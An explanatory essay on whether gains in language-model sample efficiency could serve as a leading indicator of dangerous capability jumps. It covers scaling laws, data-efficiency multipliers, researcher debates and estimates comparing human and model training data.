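# Sample efficiency as an early warning of dangerous jumps in AI capability

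## What is sample efficiency, and what makes a good warning sign?

Sample efficiency measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A child who can read after one primer is more sample-efficient than a child who needs five. The term comes from machine learning, where many papers use "data efficiency" to mean the same thing. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, learn from far more text than anyone sees in a lifetime. If a new training method suddenly closed much of that gap, the change might appear in measurements of sample efficiency before it appeared in test scores, giving early warning of dangerous AI capabilities.

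*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) describes two effects of better sample efficiency. The access effect is that people with little data can build systems that only data-rich companies could build before. The performance effect is that a company can build a stronger system with the same amount of data. A warning about the most advanced models mainly concerns the performance effect, while the access effect has more to do with who else can soon build similar ones.

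### How a language model learns

A language model reads text as tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than a word. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model works through a large body of text and learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. Developers then test it on text they kept out of training. The pretraining loss is the average of −ln(p) over the tokens in that text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in twenty would have a loss of ln(20), or about 3.0.

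Some researchers report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or 20 in that example. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats loss and perplexity as equivalent. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as training a compressor, since a program that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into a useful assistant or agent. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and receives a reward for the good ones (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*). Pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), so any measure built on that loss misses whatever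 reinforcement learning adds.

### Less data can mean more compute

Compute is the total arithmetic in a training run. One method is more compute-efficient than another if it needs less compute to reach the same level of performance. A common approximation for compute is 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens the model processes.

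For example, an old method might train a model with 1 billion parameters on a single pass through 1 billion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10^18 operations. A new method might reach the same loss with only 100 million tokens by going through them 100 times. The model would then process 10 billion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^19 operations, so the new method would use a tenth of the data but ten times the compute.

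Something close to this happened in *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), which trained eight models on the same 100 million tokens for 32 passes each and averaged their predictions. Together, the models matched the loss that a reference recipe called nanochat reaches on 996.5 million tokens, but training them took 256 passes over the data in total.

D is easy to misread in this example because the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts repeated tokens toward it. That is right for calculating compute, but only distinct tokens count toward sample efficiency, so 100 million tokens remain 100 million however often the model reads them.

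Algorithmic progress is any improvement in training methods that reduces the compute or data needed to reach a given level of performance. Faster algorithmic progress therefore does not necessarily mean that models are learning more from the same amount of data.

### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size and amount of training data. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models and fitted this curve to their final losses:

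L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word isn't always predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for limited model size, and B/D^β is the penalty for limited data. A and B set how large these penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as the model or the dataset grows.

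In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a published plot and found that the original numbers fitted it badly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size of Hoffmann and colleagues' model Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or about 1.97. With a tenth of the data, the last term grows to 0.17 and the loss rises to 2.07. The change looks small because E, which no training method can remove, accounts for most of both figures.

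In this formula, a more sample-efficient method has a smaller B or a larger β. If only B falls, the method saves the same proportion of data at every scale, but if β rises, the saving grows with the size of the dataset. A test on a small dataset then understates how much data the method will save in a large run.

The exponent β also determines how much less data a model needs when B falls. Halving B cuts the data needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 2^(1/β), which is about 6.7 with the corrected β and about 11.4 with the original value of 0.2849. Two fits to much the same experiments therefore give very different estimates of the same improvement. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to runs in which the models saw fresh text throughout, so it does not describe a model that reads the same text a hundred times.

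### The data-efficiency multiplier

Because raw differences in loss are hard to interpret, researchers express them as a data-efficiency multiplier, which is how many times more data a fixed reference method would need to match a new method's loss. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) estimate this by training the reference method on several amounts of data and fitting a curve of loss against data. They then read off the curve how much data the reference method would have needed to reach the new method's loss.

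Suppose the new method needs 100 million tokens and the reference method needs 1 billion to reach the same loss. The multiplier is 1 billion divided by 100 million, which is 10.

A multiplier means little unless the reference is named, because the same recipe can have very different multipliers against different references. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate the loss that their best recipe, which combines many large models, would reach on 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. Its multiplier is 5.17 against a standard recipe, which repeats the data and enlarges the model until it starts to memorize. Tuning the standard recipe's weight decay, a setting that restrains memorization, gave a 2.29 multiplier on its own, so the best recipe's multiplier against the tuned version is only a little over 2.

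The multiplier also depends on the choice of test. The group of eight models that Mandal and colleagues trained has a multiplier of about 10 on loss, 7.9 on one set of school science questions and 13.4 on another. Where the reference curve is nearly flat, a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in data. In the same experiments, lowering the loss by 0.044 raised the multiplier from 10 to 12.

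Comparing methods with each other partly solves this problem. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) explains that if several reference curves have similar exponents and floors, the ratio between two new methods' data efficiency is about the same whichever curve is used to convert loss into data. The ranking of the two methods can then hold even if each method's own figure changes with the curve.

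The problem gets worse over time. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) study the equivalent measure for compute, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed for a given performance. For a series of ever larger models of one modern design, this factor grows by about 63% a year when the reference is the LSTM, a type of network that language models used before 2017. If the reference is instead a plain version of the Transformer, the type that replaced the LSTM, the factor stays at two. An alarm that sounds when efficiency growth passes some threshold could therefore go off every year with an old reference and never with a recent one.

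### Three quantities with one name

Papers use "sample efficiency" for at least three different things, and a tenfold gain in one of them implies nothing definite about the others.

All the multipliers above for loss measure pretraining data in tokens. This sense of sample efficiency also comes closest to the comparison with a child learning a language.

Sample efficiency can also be measured after pretraining, by how many examples a model needs to learn a new task. Kotha and Liang gave their small models 4 million tokens from a target field, such as mathematics or computer code, in training runs of 4 billion tokens. Mixing ordinary web text back in during fine-tuning worked as well as having up to 1.87 times as much target data. Because this measure counts only the target data, a model can appear to learn very quickly thanks to the general text it has already trained on, much as an experienced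 programmer picks up another programming language in a week.

In reinforcement learning, a sample is an attempt at a problem, or sometimes a judgement on an attempt. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports an algorithm that needed fewer than 20,000 human choices between pairs of answers to match an older method that used 200,000. This more than tenfold gain saves human raters' time but doesn't reduce the pretraining text needed. Even within reinforcement learning, a run with 1,000 problems and 64 attempts at each has used either 1,000 samples or 64,000, depending on whether problems or attempts are counted.

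An AI agent's attempts vary in the resources they use, since one attempt may involve a dozen web searches and thousands of tokens. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) therefore separates training examples, interactions with the environment and compute, and argues that comparisons are meaningful only when researchers report data and compute together.

### Dangerous capabilities and capability jumps

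A dangerous capability is one that could cause severe harm if people misused it or lost control of it. Examples include advanced skill at cyberattacks and automated AI research. Some developers name such capabilities in advance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with only basic technical training create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

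A capability jump is a rise in capability well above what the earlier trend predicted. A model might improve at translation far more than expected without harming anyone, and a dangerous capability might develop gradually, as the trend predicted. Early warning is most useful when a jump is dangerous, because people who planned around the trend will be unprepared.

Identifying a jump requires a scale for capability and a trend to compare against. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds a scale from the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standardized tests for AI. The method assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, so that a model scores about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a running measure published by the research group Epoch AI, uses the same method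 with different units. The size of a jump is perhaps stated most plainly as time ahead of the trend. On the original scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, so a model 0.55 units above the trend would have arrived a year early.

Pretraining loss can break from its trend too. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A sevenfold change in the slope of loss may not be a sevenfold change in anything else. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale of AI capability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does, so the same advance can look like a leap on one measure and a small step on another. Claims about jumps are safest when they specify the scale and the jump appears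 on more than one.

### Five tests for a leading indicator

A leading indicator is a measure that moves before the event it is meant to warn of. Five tests help to tell a useful one from a curiosity:

1. Lead time. How long before the jump does the indicator move, and is that long enough for anyone to act? An indicator that moves on the day the benchmark scores come out adds nothing to them.
2. Missed events. How many jumps arrive with no signal beforehand?
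3. False alarms. How often does the indicator move when no jump follows?
4. Measurability by outsiders. Can regulators and independent researchers take the measurement themselves, or must they trust the company's figure?
5. Resistance to gaming. Can a developer improve or worsen the figure without changing what its models can do?

Lowering an indicator's threshold catches more jumps but also causes more false alarms. When jumps are rare, most alarms can be false even if the indicator catches most jumps. Suppose 5 in every 100 new models bring a dangerous jump, and an indicator catches 80% of those jumps but also goes off for 10% of the other models. It will raise about 13 or 14 alarms, and only 4 of them will be real. Such an indicator could still justify a closer look at a model, but hardly a halt to its training.

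The last two tests are also in tension. OpenAI measured its published losses on text from its own codebase. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement without that text, but if OpenAI released it, the text could end up in training data and make later models score better than they should. Multipliers are easier to manipulate, because a developer that wanted to look unremarkable could compare its new method with a very strong reference.

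## Why might better sample efficiency come before a dangerous jump?

AI companies can buy more chips, but for some skills they cannot easily get more data, because few examples exist or each one is expensive to produce. A training method that needed far fewer examples would remove that obstacle, and a company could use it immediately on hardware it already owns. Skills that had lagged for lack of data might then catch up within a single round of training. If researchers had already seen the method work in small experiments, they would have had some warning.

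### What the argument assumes

First, someone must have compute to spare. This is a plausible assumption if the new method saves both data and compute. It is less plausible if the method saves data by making extra passes over the same text, as the eight models of Mandal and colleagues did, because a company that already devotes most of its chips to one training run cannot make that run ten times larger. Datasets for narrow skills are small, though, so even a method that uses ten times as much compute on each example may add little to the total.

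This argument also assumes that models lack the dangerous skill because data is scarce. Tucker and colleagues distinguish data that does not exist, such as further texts in an ancient language, from data that is expensive to collect, such as chemical tests, real-world experiments, robot trials and human judgements. Data from hands-on work with pathogens or toxic chemicals seems to belong in the second group. Data for cyberattacks is less scarce, since public code is plentiful and a program can often check whether an attack succeeded. AI research lies in between. Code is abundant but examples of good research taste are much scarcer, according to *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI.

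Better data efficiency helps most where data is scarcest. Tucker and colleagues write performance as a function f(d) of the amount of data d, and they model better data efficiency in two ways. In the first, the learner performs as if it had a fixed extra amount of data c, so performance becomes f(d + c). This suits a model that transfers what it learned elsewhere. An extra 100 million tokens multiplies a 10-million-token dataset by eleven but adds only 1% to a 10-billion-token one. In the second, each example is worth more by a factor of a, the data-efficiency multiplier, so performance becomes f(a × d).

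Even a sample-efficiency multiplier that is the same at every scale lowers the loss more when the dataset is small. Under the corrected scaling law, a multiplier of 10 removes 57% of the loss caused by limited data. That lowers the total loss by 0.61 for a model trained on 1 billion tokens, but by only 0.04 for one trained on 1.4 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments used general text, so these numbers only illustrate what might happen in a narrow field.

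The learning method also has to work on the skill in question. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but DeepMind's AlphaZero program, which learns by playing against itself, mastered both games with the same learning algorithm. Forethought uses this distinction between a trained network and its learning algorithm to argue that a method developed on digital tasks would probably also work on physical ones. The method would not help where nobody has recorded the relevant practice, because even a very fast learner needs something to learn from.

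Finally, capability must rise sharply, and someone must measure the new method before training a large model with it. If sample efficiency improves by a few percent a month, capability may rise just as smoothly, with no jump to warn of. But a smooth gain can still have abrupt effects when a task has many steps. Tucker and colleagues point out that a system with a 99% chance of getting each task right completes 99 tasks on average before its first error, while one with a 99.9% chance completes 999. The second system could realistically carry out an attack that takes several hundred correct steps in a row, but the first could not.

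### Who gains first

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) apply the access effect and the performance effect to compute instead of data. They measure the performance a developer gets per dollar of training compute, which reflects both cheaper chips and better algorithms. The access effect can be fast. Training a system to classify ImageNet photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

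The model divides AI developers into three groups: companies that spend heavily to advance the frontier, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics who can afford little. It assumes that each group's spending stays constant, that all groups benefit equally from efficiency gains, and that each group can use only the AI systems it trains. If a dangerous capability appears once a system's performance passes a certain level, the biggest spenders will reach that level first as efficiency improves, followed by the middle group and then by individuals and academics. By then, the biggest spenders will have moved on to capabilities that nobody else has.

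Tucker and colleagues found it only partly correct that better data efficiency would erode the lead of data-rich companies. If everyone can use the new method, the company with the most data still has the best system, and it may be the only one whose system passes the threshold at which a skill becomes useful. Their analysis leaves out the cost of computing. Including it would probably strengthen the leaders' position, since a group with little data and few chips could not run a method that uses more computing to make up for less data.

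The people most likely to see the signal work for the company that is about to use the method, and that company decides how soon to move from a promising small experiment to a full training run. Outsiders may get no warning until the product comes out. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that large companies may keep their advances to themselves, which would also widen their lead.

The public has somewhat longer before the capability spreads. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the first discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors the "critical period". They want governments to use this period to build defences and, where necessary, restrict inputs such as laboratory equipment. The period could be short. *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Patel, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months.

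Efficiency gains can help both attackers and defenders. As Tucker and colleagues note, a system that can fake a video of someone from 32 frames is more dangerous than one that needs thousands of hours of footage. But a system that finds software flaws helps defenders repair them as well as attackers exploit them. Better data efficiency would also make it cheaper to train models on careful human feedback, which some safety methods depend on. A jump in sample efficiency is therefore a reason to investigate a model, including whether it helps attackers or defenders more.

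### Would the gap close abruptly?

Researchers disagree about whether machines will match human sample efficiency in one step, in many small steps, or not for a long time.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, predicts in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models will never become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at figuring things out in essentially every field. He thinks a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human cortex, will replace them. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train such a system to human level from scratch. He estimates that the approach will go from looking irrelevant to producing superintelligence in zero to two years, with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research.

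Byrnes expects such speed from a system that, unlike a language model, doesn't imitate human text. Imitation makes language models useful early but limits how capable they can become. Without it, a system has to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, and Byrnes thinks most of the difficulty lies in becoming useful at all. After that, a little more research and training would take the system past the best humans, so companies might never sell a weaker version.

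In that scenario, benchmark scores for commercial models would give no warning. Sample-efficiency tests might, but only if someone ran them on obscure research prototypes. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of people and groups to be able to afford the hardware, so governments could not rely on watching large data centres either.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* that a weaker, less efficient version of the new system would come first. He expects someone to automate large parts of AI research with an early version on a much bigger cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also smooth the transition by combining the new algorithm with language models or training it partly on imitation. He estimates from AlphaZero's results at Go that going from a skilled human level to far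 beyond the best human would take 30 to 300 times more compute.

Byrnes replied that imitation would probably hinder the new kind of learner, and that his claim covers only the period after the system starts doing impressive things that language models cannot do. He compared language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go system. Those programs played well but fell short of the best humans. Greenblatt answered that, on this comparison, language models would automate a substantial share of human work before the breakthrough, so the world would be much better prepared than Byrnes's essay suggests.

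Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, returns to the dispute with evidence from language models. He estimates that better learning algorithms, excluding the Transformer and well-chosen training settings, have made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018. He takes this as a hint that researchers quickly get close to the limit of any one approach, and would do so with a new one too. He does not consider the analogy strong evidence. The small gain could also mean that developers had easier ways to improve their models, such as buying more chips and data.

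Yarrow Bouchard draws a different conclusion from the same gap. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (Bouchard, 2025) lists data efficiency among six problems that researchers must solve before building AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that thinks, plans and learns as competently as a human). One example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that imitated 971,000 human games of StarCraft II, about 18.5 years of continuous play, before it began improving by playing against itself. Bouchard considers AGI very unlikely within five to ten years and declines to guess beyond that, since nobody knows how to solve the six problems.

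Bouchard overstates the case in claiming that language models have made no progress on any of the six. Forethought points out that models already learn far more efficiently from examples in their prompts than they do in training. Bouchard's advice to judge progress by research on the underlying problems, rather than rely on question-and-answer benchmarks, is more useful. Following it would make sample efficiency one of the main things to watch, though Bouchard doubts that anyone can yet express such progress as a number.

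Byrnes has said that Bouchard's position is compatible with his own. He puts the new paradigm "probably" 5 to 25 years away. Researchers can fail to solve a problem for a decade and then solve it within months, so years of flat sample-efficiency measurements would not be strong evidence that a jump is far off.

Researchers who expect gradual progress think that much of the gap in sample efficiency between humans and AI comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent years seeing, moving and judging distances, while a new network starts with no experience. These researchers expect the remaining gap to narrow as developers use larger models, more synthetic data and more practice in simulated worlds. Most of these techniques use extra compute to make up for limited data. The gains would then come steadily, mainly at companies with many chips, and governments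 could still learn a good deal by monitoring large data centres.

Byrnes agrees that the driving comparison is unfair as usually stated. But he argues that if earlier experience explained the whole difference, a developer could train an existing general-purpose algorithm on the equivalent of eighteen years of videos, games and books, add 30 hours of driving, and get a competent driver. Nobody has managed this. Gradualists reply that a car's computer is too small for the network this would take, and that whatever is missing will probably need more compute too.

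Byrnes also thinks it misleading not to count simulated practice. If AlphaZero could learn the rules from 100 real games and play its other 40 million "in its head", he would still regard the 40 million as important. The disagreement behind these examples is about how much compute human-like efficiency requires. If it requires a lot, a few large companies will get it first and in stages, but if it requires little, it could appear almost anywhere and all at once.

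Sample efficiency plays only a small part in Byrnes's forecast, which rests mainly on his estimate of how much computation the brain performs. A sudden gain in sample efficiency would be consistent with his forecast but wouldn't show that one graphics card is enough.

### Models can improve by adding data

The strongest reason to doubt the signal is that companies may not need more sample-efficient models to improve AI capability. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thinks their progress has come mostly from more and better data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he writes that it is unclear whether training has become much more sample-efficient in the last few years, and he estimates that humans are close to a million times more sample-efficient than AI models.

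Patel describes reinforcement learning as another way of producing data, because the model learns from its own correct attempts much as it learned from text. This works only if the model already has some chance of succeeding, so companies first pay people to write worked examples. Patel says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and the firms supplying this material earn billions of dollars a year. A model may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice.

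Models can become powerful despite this waste. It would not be worth training a person who had to read every public code repository to become a competent programmer, but a company can train a model this way once and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

If Patel is right, a developer could give a model a dangerous skill by commissioning enough examples, without any change in sample efficiency. Under the five tests, this would be a missed event.

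Two other sources give his account some support. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) attributes a large fraction of what is called algorithmic progress to better data, but bases this on experience and gives no detailed evidence. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also raises the possibility that better data explains most of the gain.

Patel's evidence is indirect. He argues that rivals catch up within months because they can copy data by collecting a model's answers, but cannot copy training tricks they never see. However, rivals also read published research and hire each other's staff, so they might catch up quickly even if training tricks mattered a great deal. Still, the multipliers of 5 to 10 from small experiments do not refute him, because those experiments used at most 200 million tokens and the largest models train on trillions.

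His objection does not address what would happen if a company did find a much better learner. Patel (2025) argued in an earlier essay, *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, that the current approach of training on checkable outcomes makes little sense if a human-like learner is close. Heavy spending on expert examples therefore suggests that companies do not expect such a learner soon. If one of them suddenly cut that spending while its models kept improving, outsiders would have good reason to ask why.

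### Could the efficient learner arrive too late to be a warning?

A much more efficient learner, if one is coming, may arrive after the first dangerous jump. Forethought expects AI to match people at AI research while it still needs far more data than they do to learn a new skill. A software intelligence explosion would follow, in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that their research ability rises sharply without a matching increase in chips. An AI that learns new skills from about as little data as people need would come out of that process, probably late in it. Automated AI research is itself a dangerous capability, so a warning based on sample efficiency would come after the explosion had started.

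Forethought's analysis addresses a different question, whether a lack of data would prevent the explosion. It finds that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. If skills learned through reinforcement learning continue to transfer poorly, companies may have to build training data for most of the varied work that AI researchers do.

Forethought expects two slowdowns once the explosion is under way. It calls the first the paradigm tax. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of human-written tutorials, posts and programs. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it, and a model with poor sample efficiency will not learn much from a handful of AI-written papers. The second slowdown comes when training data reaches the quality of the best human work. Companies can reach that level by hiring experts, but to go further, AI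 has to create better examples than any that exist.

Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. It also argues that progress would still accelerate, because the problems make each step harder by roughly the same proportion. If three successive advances would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months, adding 50% to each gives 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each step still takes half as long as the one before. But if each new technique were further from anything humans had written about, and so harder to learn than the last, the proportional delay would grow and could cancel the acceleration.

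The gain might also be hard to see in pretraining. Forethought is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match human sample efficiency, and expects that much of the improvement may come from learning within the prompt, synthetic data or an entirely new approach. A multiplier based on pretraining tokens could miss gains from all three.

An efficient learner would give better warning of AI's later spread from research into the rest of the economy, because it would still need real examples of each job. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, they would produce about 300 years of experience in four months. Many companies would be reluctant to share such recordings, but Forethought guesses that AI could still learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. Outsiders would have those months to prepare only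 if the developer told them the learner existed.

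## How much data does a person learn from, and is the comparison fair?

Patel estimates that people are close to a million times more sample-efficient than AI models. He divides the number of tokens in a large training set by the number of words a person hears and reads while growing up. Other researchers do the same division with very different inputs and get ten thousand. The person and the model being compared also don't have the same abilities.

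### Counting a child's words

The most common estimate of how many words a child hears is based on recordings made by 329 English-speaking families in the Denver area between 2006 and 2009. They recorded whole days with children aged 2 months to 4 years, using devices small enough to fit in a child's chest pocket, and software estimated how many words adults spoke within range. The average was about 13,000 words in a twelve-hour day, or 4.7 million a year. This includes speech the children only overheard but excludes television. The count barely changed with age after the first few months, although two families could easily differ by 5,000 or 6,000 words a day.

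Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, used these recordings to set the data limit for BabyLM, a competition to train language models on roughly as many words as a child hears. They estimated that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12, and rounded up to 100 million. The recordings stop at age 4, so the figures for the last two thirds of that period are extrapolated. School and reading probably add enough words to justify rounding up. The competition also has a smaller dataset of 10 million words, about what a child hears in the first two to five years.

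In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that is nearly 12 million words a year and about 200 million by adulthood. His hourly rate is almost twice what the Denver recorders picked up, but it includes reading.

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank takes a million words a month as a soft upper bound on the speech around a child, or about 60 million words by age 5 and 200 million by age 20. Someone who also reads two or three books a week for 10 to 15 years might reach 400 million. For children in homes with little talk, he uses 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by age 5 and about 30 million by age 20. Those children can still learn the rules of a new board game at school, so 30 million words may be closer to what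 a person needs than 400 million.

### Why the published ratios differ so much

The training sets vary in size even more than the human figures do. Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. A LessWrong forum essay, written partly in reply to Byrnes, gives the training set sizes of leading open models, including 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Dividing each of these by each human figure gives the following ratios.

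| Human figure | Words | Chinchilla (1.4 trillion tokens) | Llama 3.1 (15 trillion) | Llama 4 Scout (40 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank's lower bound, age 20 | 30 million | 47,000 | 500,000 | 1,300,000 |
| BabyLM, age 12 | 100 million | 14,000 | 150,000 | 400,000 |
| Patel, adulthood | 200 million | 7,000 | 75,000 | 200,000 |
| Frank's upper bound, age 20 | 400 million | 3,500 | 38,000 | 100,000 |

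Counting each word as one token makes every ratio slightly too high, because a token is somewhat shorter than a word. This error hardly matters when the ratios in the table range from 3,500 to over a million.

Warstadt and colleagues put the gap between people and language models at three or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Frank puts it at four or five for children and at least three for the most literate adults. Both estimates refer to models from 2023 or earlier. Patel says current models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. His figure of 200 million words for a person gives a ratio of a million only if the training set holds 200 trillion, which is within his range but five times the size of Llama 4 Scout's.

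Some popular comparisons express the same gap in years. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025), a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. The institute doesn't explain how it got this figure, but dividing 500 billion tokens, the size Frank gives for the training set of OpenAI's GPT-3, by 5.4 million words a year gives about the same result.

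Between Chinchilla and Llama 4 Scout, the ratio of model to human data grew 29-fold because companies used more text, not because models became worse learners. Companies often used more than the model needed to reach its level of performance, because a small model trained for a long time is cheaper to run than a large one trained briefly. The rule of thumb from Hoffmann and colleagues' work is 20 tokens per parameter, and *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that developers deliberately go far past it for this reason. A training set's size therefore shows how much data a company chose to use, which can be much more than its method required.

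These ratios also don't compare learners at the same level of performance, as a measure of sample efficiency should. A twelve-year-old who has taken in 100 million words speaks one or two languages well. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens can discuss contract law in most of the world's major languages, but may still fail at something the twelve-year-old finds easy. Frank adds that researchers usually give language models complex reasoning problems and children simple tasks with plenty of help. He still expects fairer tests to leave a gap, because adults pass most of the same tests after exposure to far less language.

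### Do the senses make up the difference?

A child also sees, hears and touches things. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known estimate of how much data this adds, and repeated it on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second, about 10^15 bytes have reached the child's visual cortex. A training set of 10^13 tokens at two bytes each comes to 2 × 10^13 bytes, so the child has taken in over 50 times as much data as the training set contains. Under the same assumptions, a 12-year-old would have taken in about 170 times as much.

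The LessWrong essay corrects several of these inputs. LeCun's figure of 20 megabytes a second assumes that each of 2 million nerve fibres carries 10 bytes a second. Measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest about 10 bits a second per fibre, an eighth as much. The two eyes also see largely the same scene, so the essay counts the second eye as adding only a fifth to the first eye's data. The total is then 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 × 10^15 bits over the roughly 200 million seconds a child is awake before age 12.

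The essay's figure for the text is 40 trillion tokens at about 4 bits each after good compression, or 1.6 × 10^14 bits. By that count, the child's eyes have delivered about 15 times as much information as the text. Counting two bytes per token, as LeCun did, would cut the ratio to about 4. Pretraining loss is another way to estimate the bits per token, and Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 equals about 2.8 bits, which would raise the ratio to 21.

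The rate per fibre is less certain than the figure of 15 suggests. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses*, which covers several experiments, reports averages of 13 and 21 bits a second for two groups of guinea-pig cells, but only 2 to 3 for rabbit cells responding to flashing spots.

A bigger problem is that the estimate depends on where the data rate is measured. According to *The restless brain*, only about a million bits a second leave the retina, and 10,000 reach the layer of visual cortex that receives the signal. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the senses together gather a billion bits a second, while a person's behaviour conveys about 10. The table multiplies each rate by the same 200 million seconds and compares the result with the same text.

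| Where the flow is measured | Bits per second | Total by age 12, relative to 40 trillion tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| All the senses, Zheng and Meister | 1,000,000,000 | 1,250 times as much |
| Optic nerves, LeCun's rate | 160,000,000 | 200 times as much |
| Optic nerves, corrected rate | 12,000,000 | 15 times as much |
| Leaving the retina, *The restless brain* | 1,000,000 | slightly more |
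| Arriving in visual cortex, *The restless brain* | 10,000 | one eightieth |
| Behaviour, Zheng and Meister | 10 | one eighty-thousandth |

The range is so wide that someone could support almost any conclusion about sensory data by picking the right row. Patel prefers to count in tokens and guesses that the senses supply tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood. By his estimate, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens has had about 15 to 1,500 times as much data as an adult. According to the LessWrong essay, the sensory stream, counted in tokens, plausibly matches or exceeds the largest text collections.

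Patel and Byrnes both answer the sensory argument by pointing to people who lack a sense. People blind from birth are as intelligent as anyone else, even though vision supplies most sensory data. Byrnes makes the same point about deafblind people, and adds that anyone who counts a child's visual data should also count the images that AI companies train on. Patel notes that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, which is still enough.

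Neither of them cites a study, and the strength of the argument depends on how much data the other senses carry. Byrnes thinks vision accounts for over 99% of it, in which case a blind child misses nearly everything LeCun counted. The LessWrong essay's guess is that the other senses might double the visual total, so a blind child would keep about half. Deafblind people are harder to explain for anyone who thinks the volume of data matters, because so much of their data has to come through touch.

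Even so, the argument counts only against the sheer quantity of sensory data. A blind child still picks up a cup, drops it and hears the word "cup" in the same few seconds. Frank lists this link between words and experience as one possible explanation for the gap, along with innate knowledge and the way adults simplify their speech and respond to what the child says. Caroline Rowland, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, puts more weight on the child's own activity, such as pointing at things or crawling towards a new toy. These are proposed mechanisms, without estimates of how much each contributes. If they are right, 100 million words in a child's life teach more than the same number in a text file.

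### Does evolution count as training?

Many psychologists think infants are born expecting the world to contain objects and agents, and hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped the brain they learn with. On this view, pretraining a model corresponds to evolution plus childhood, so comparing it with childhood alone is unfair.

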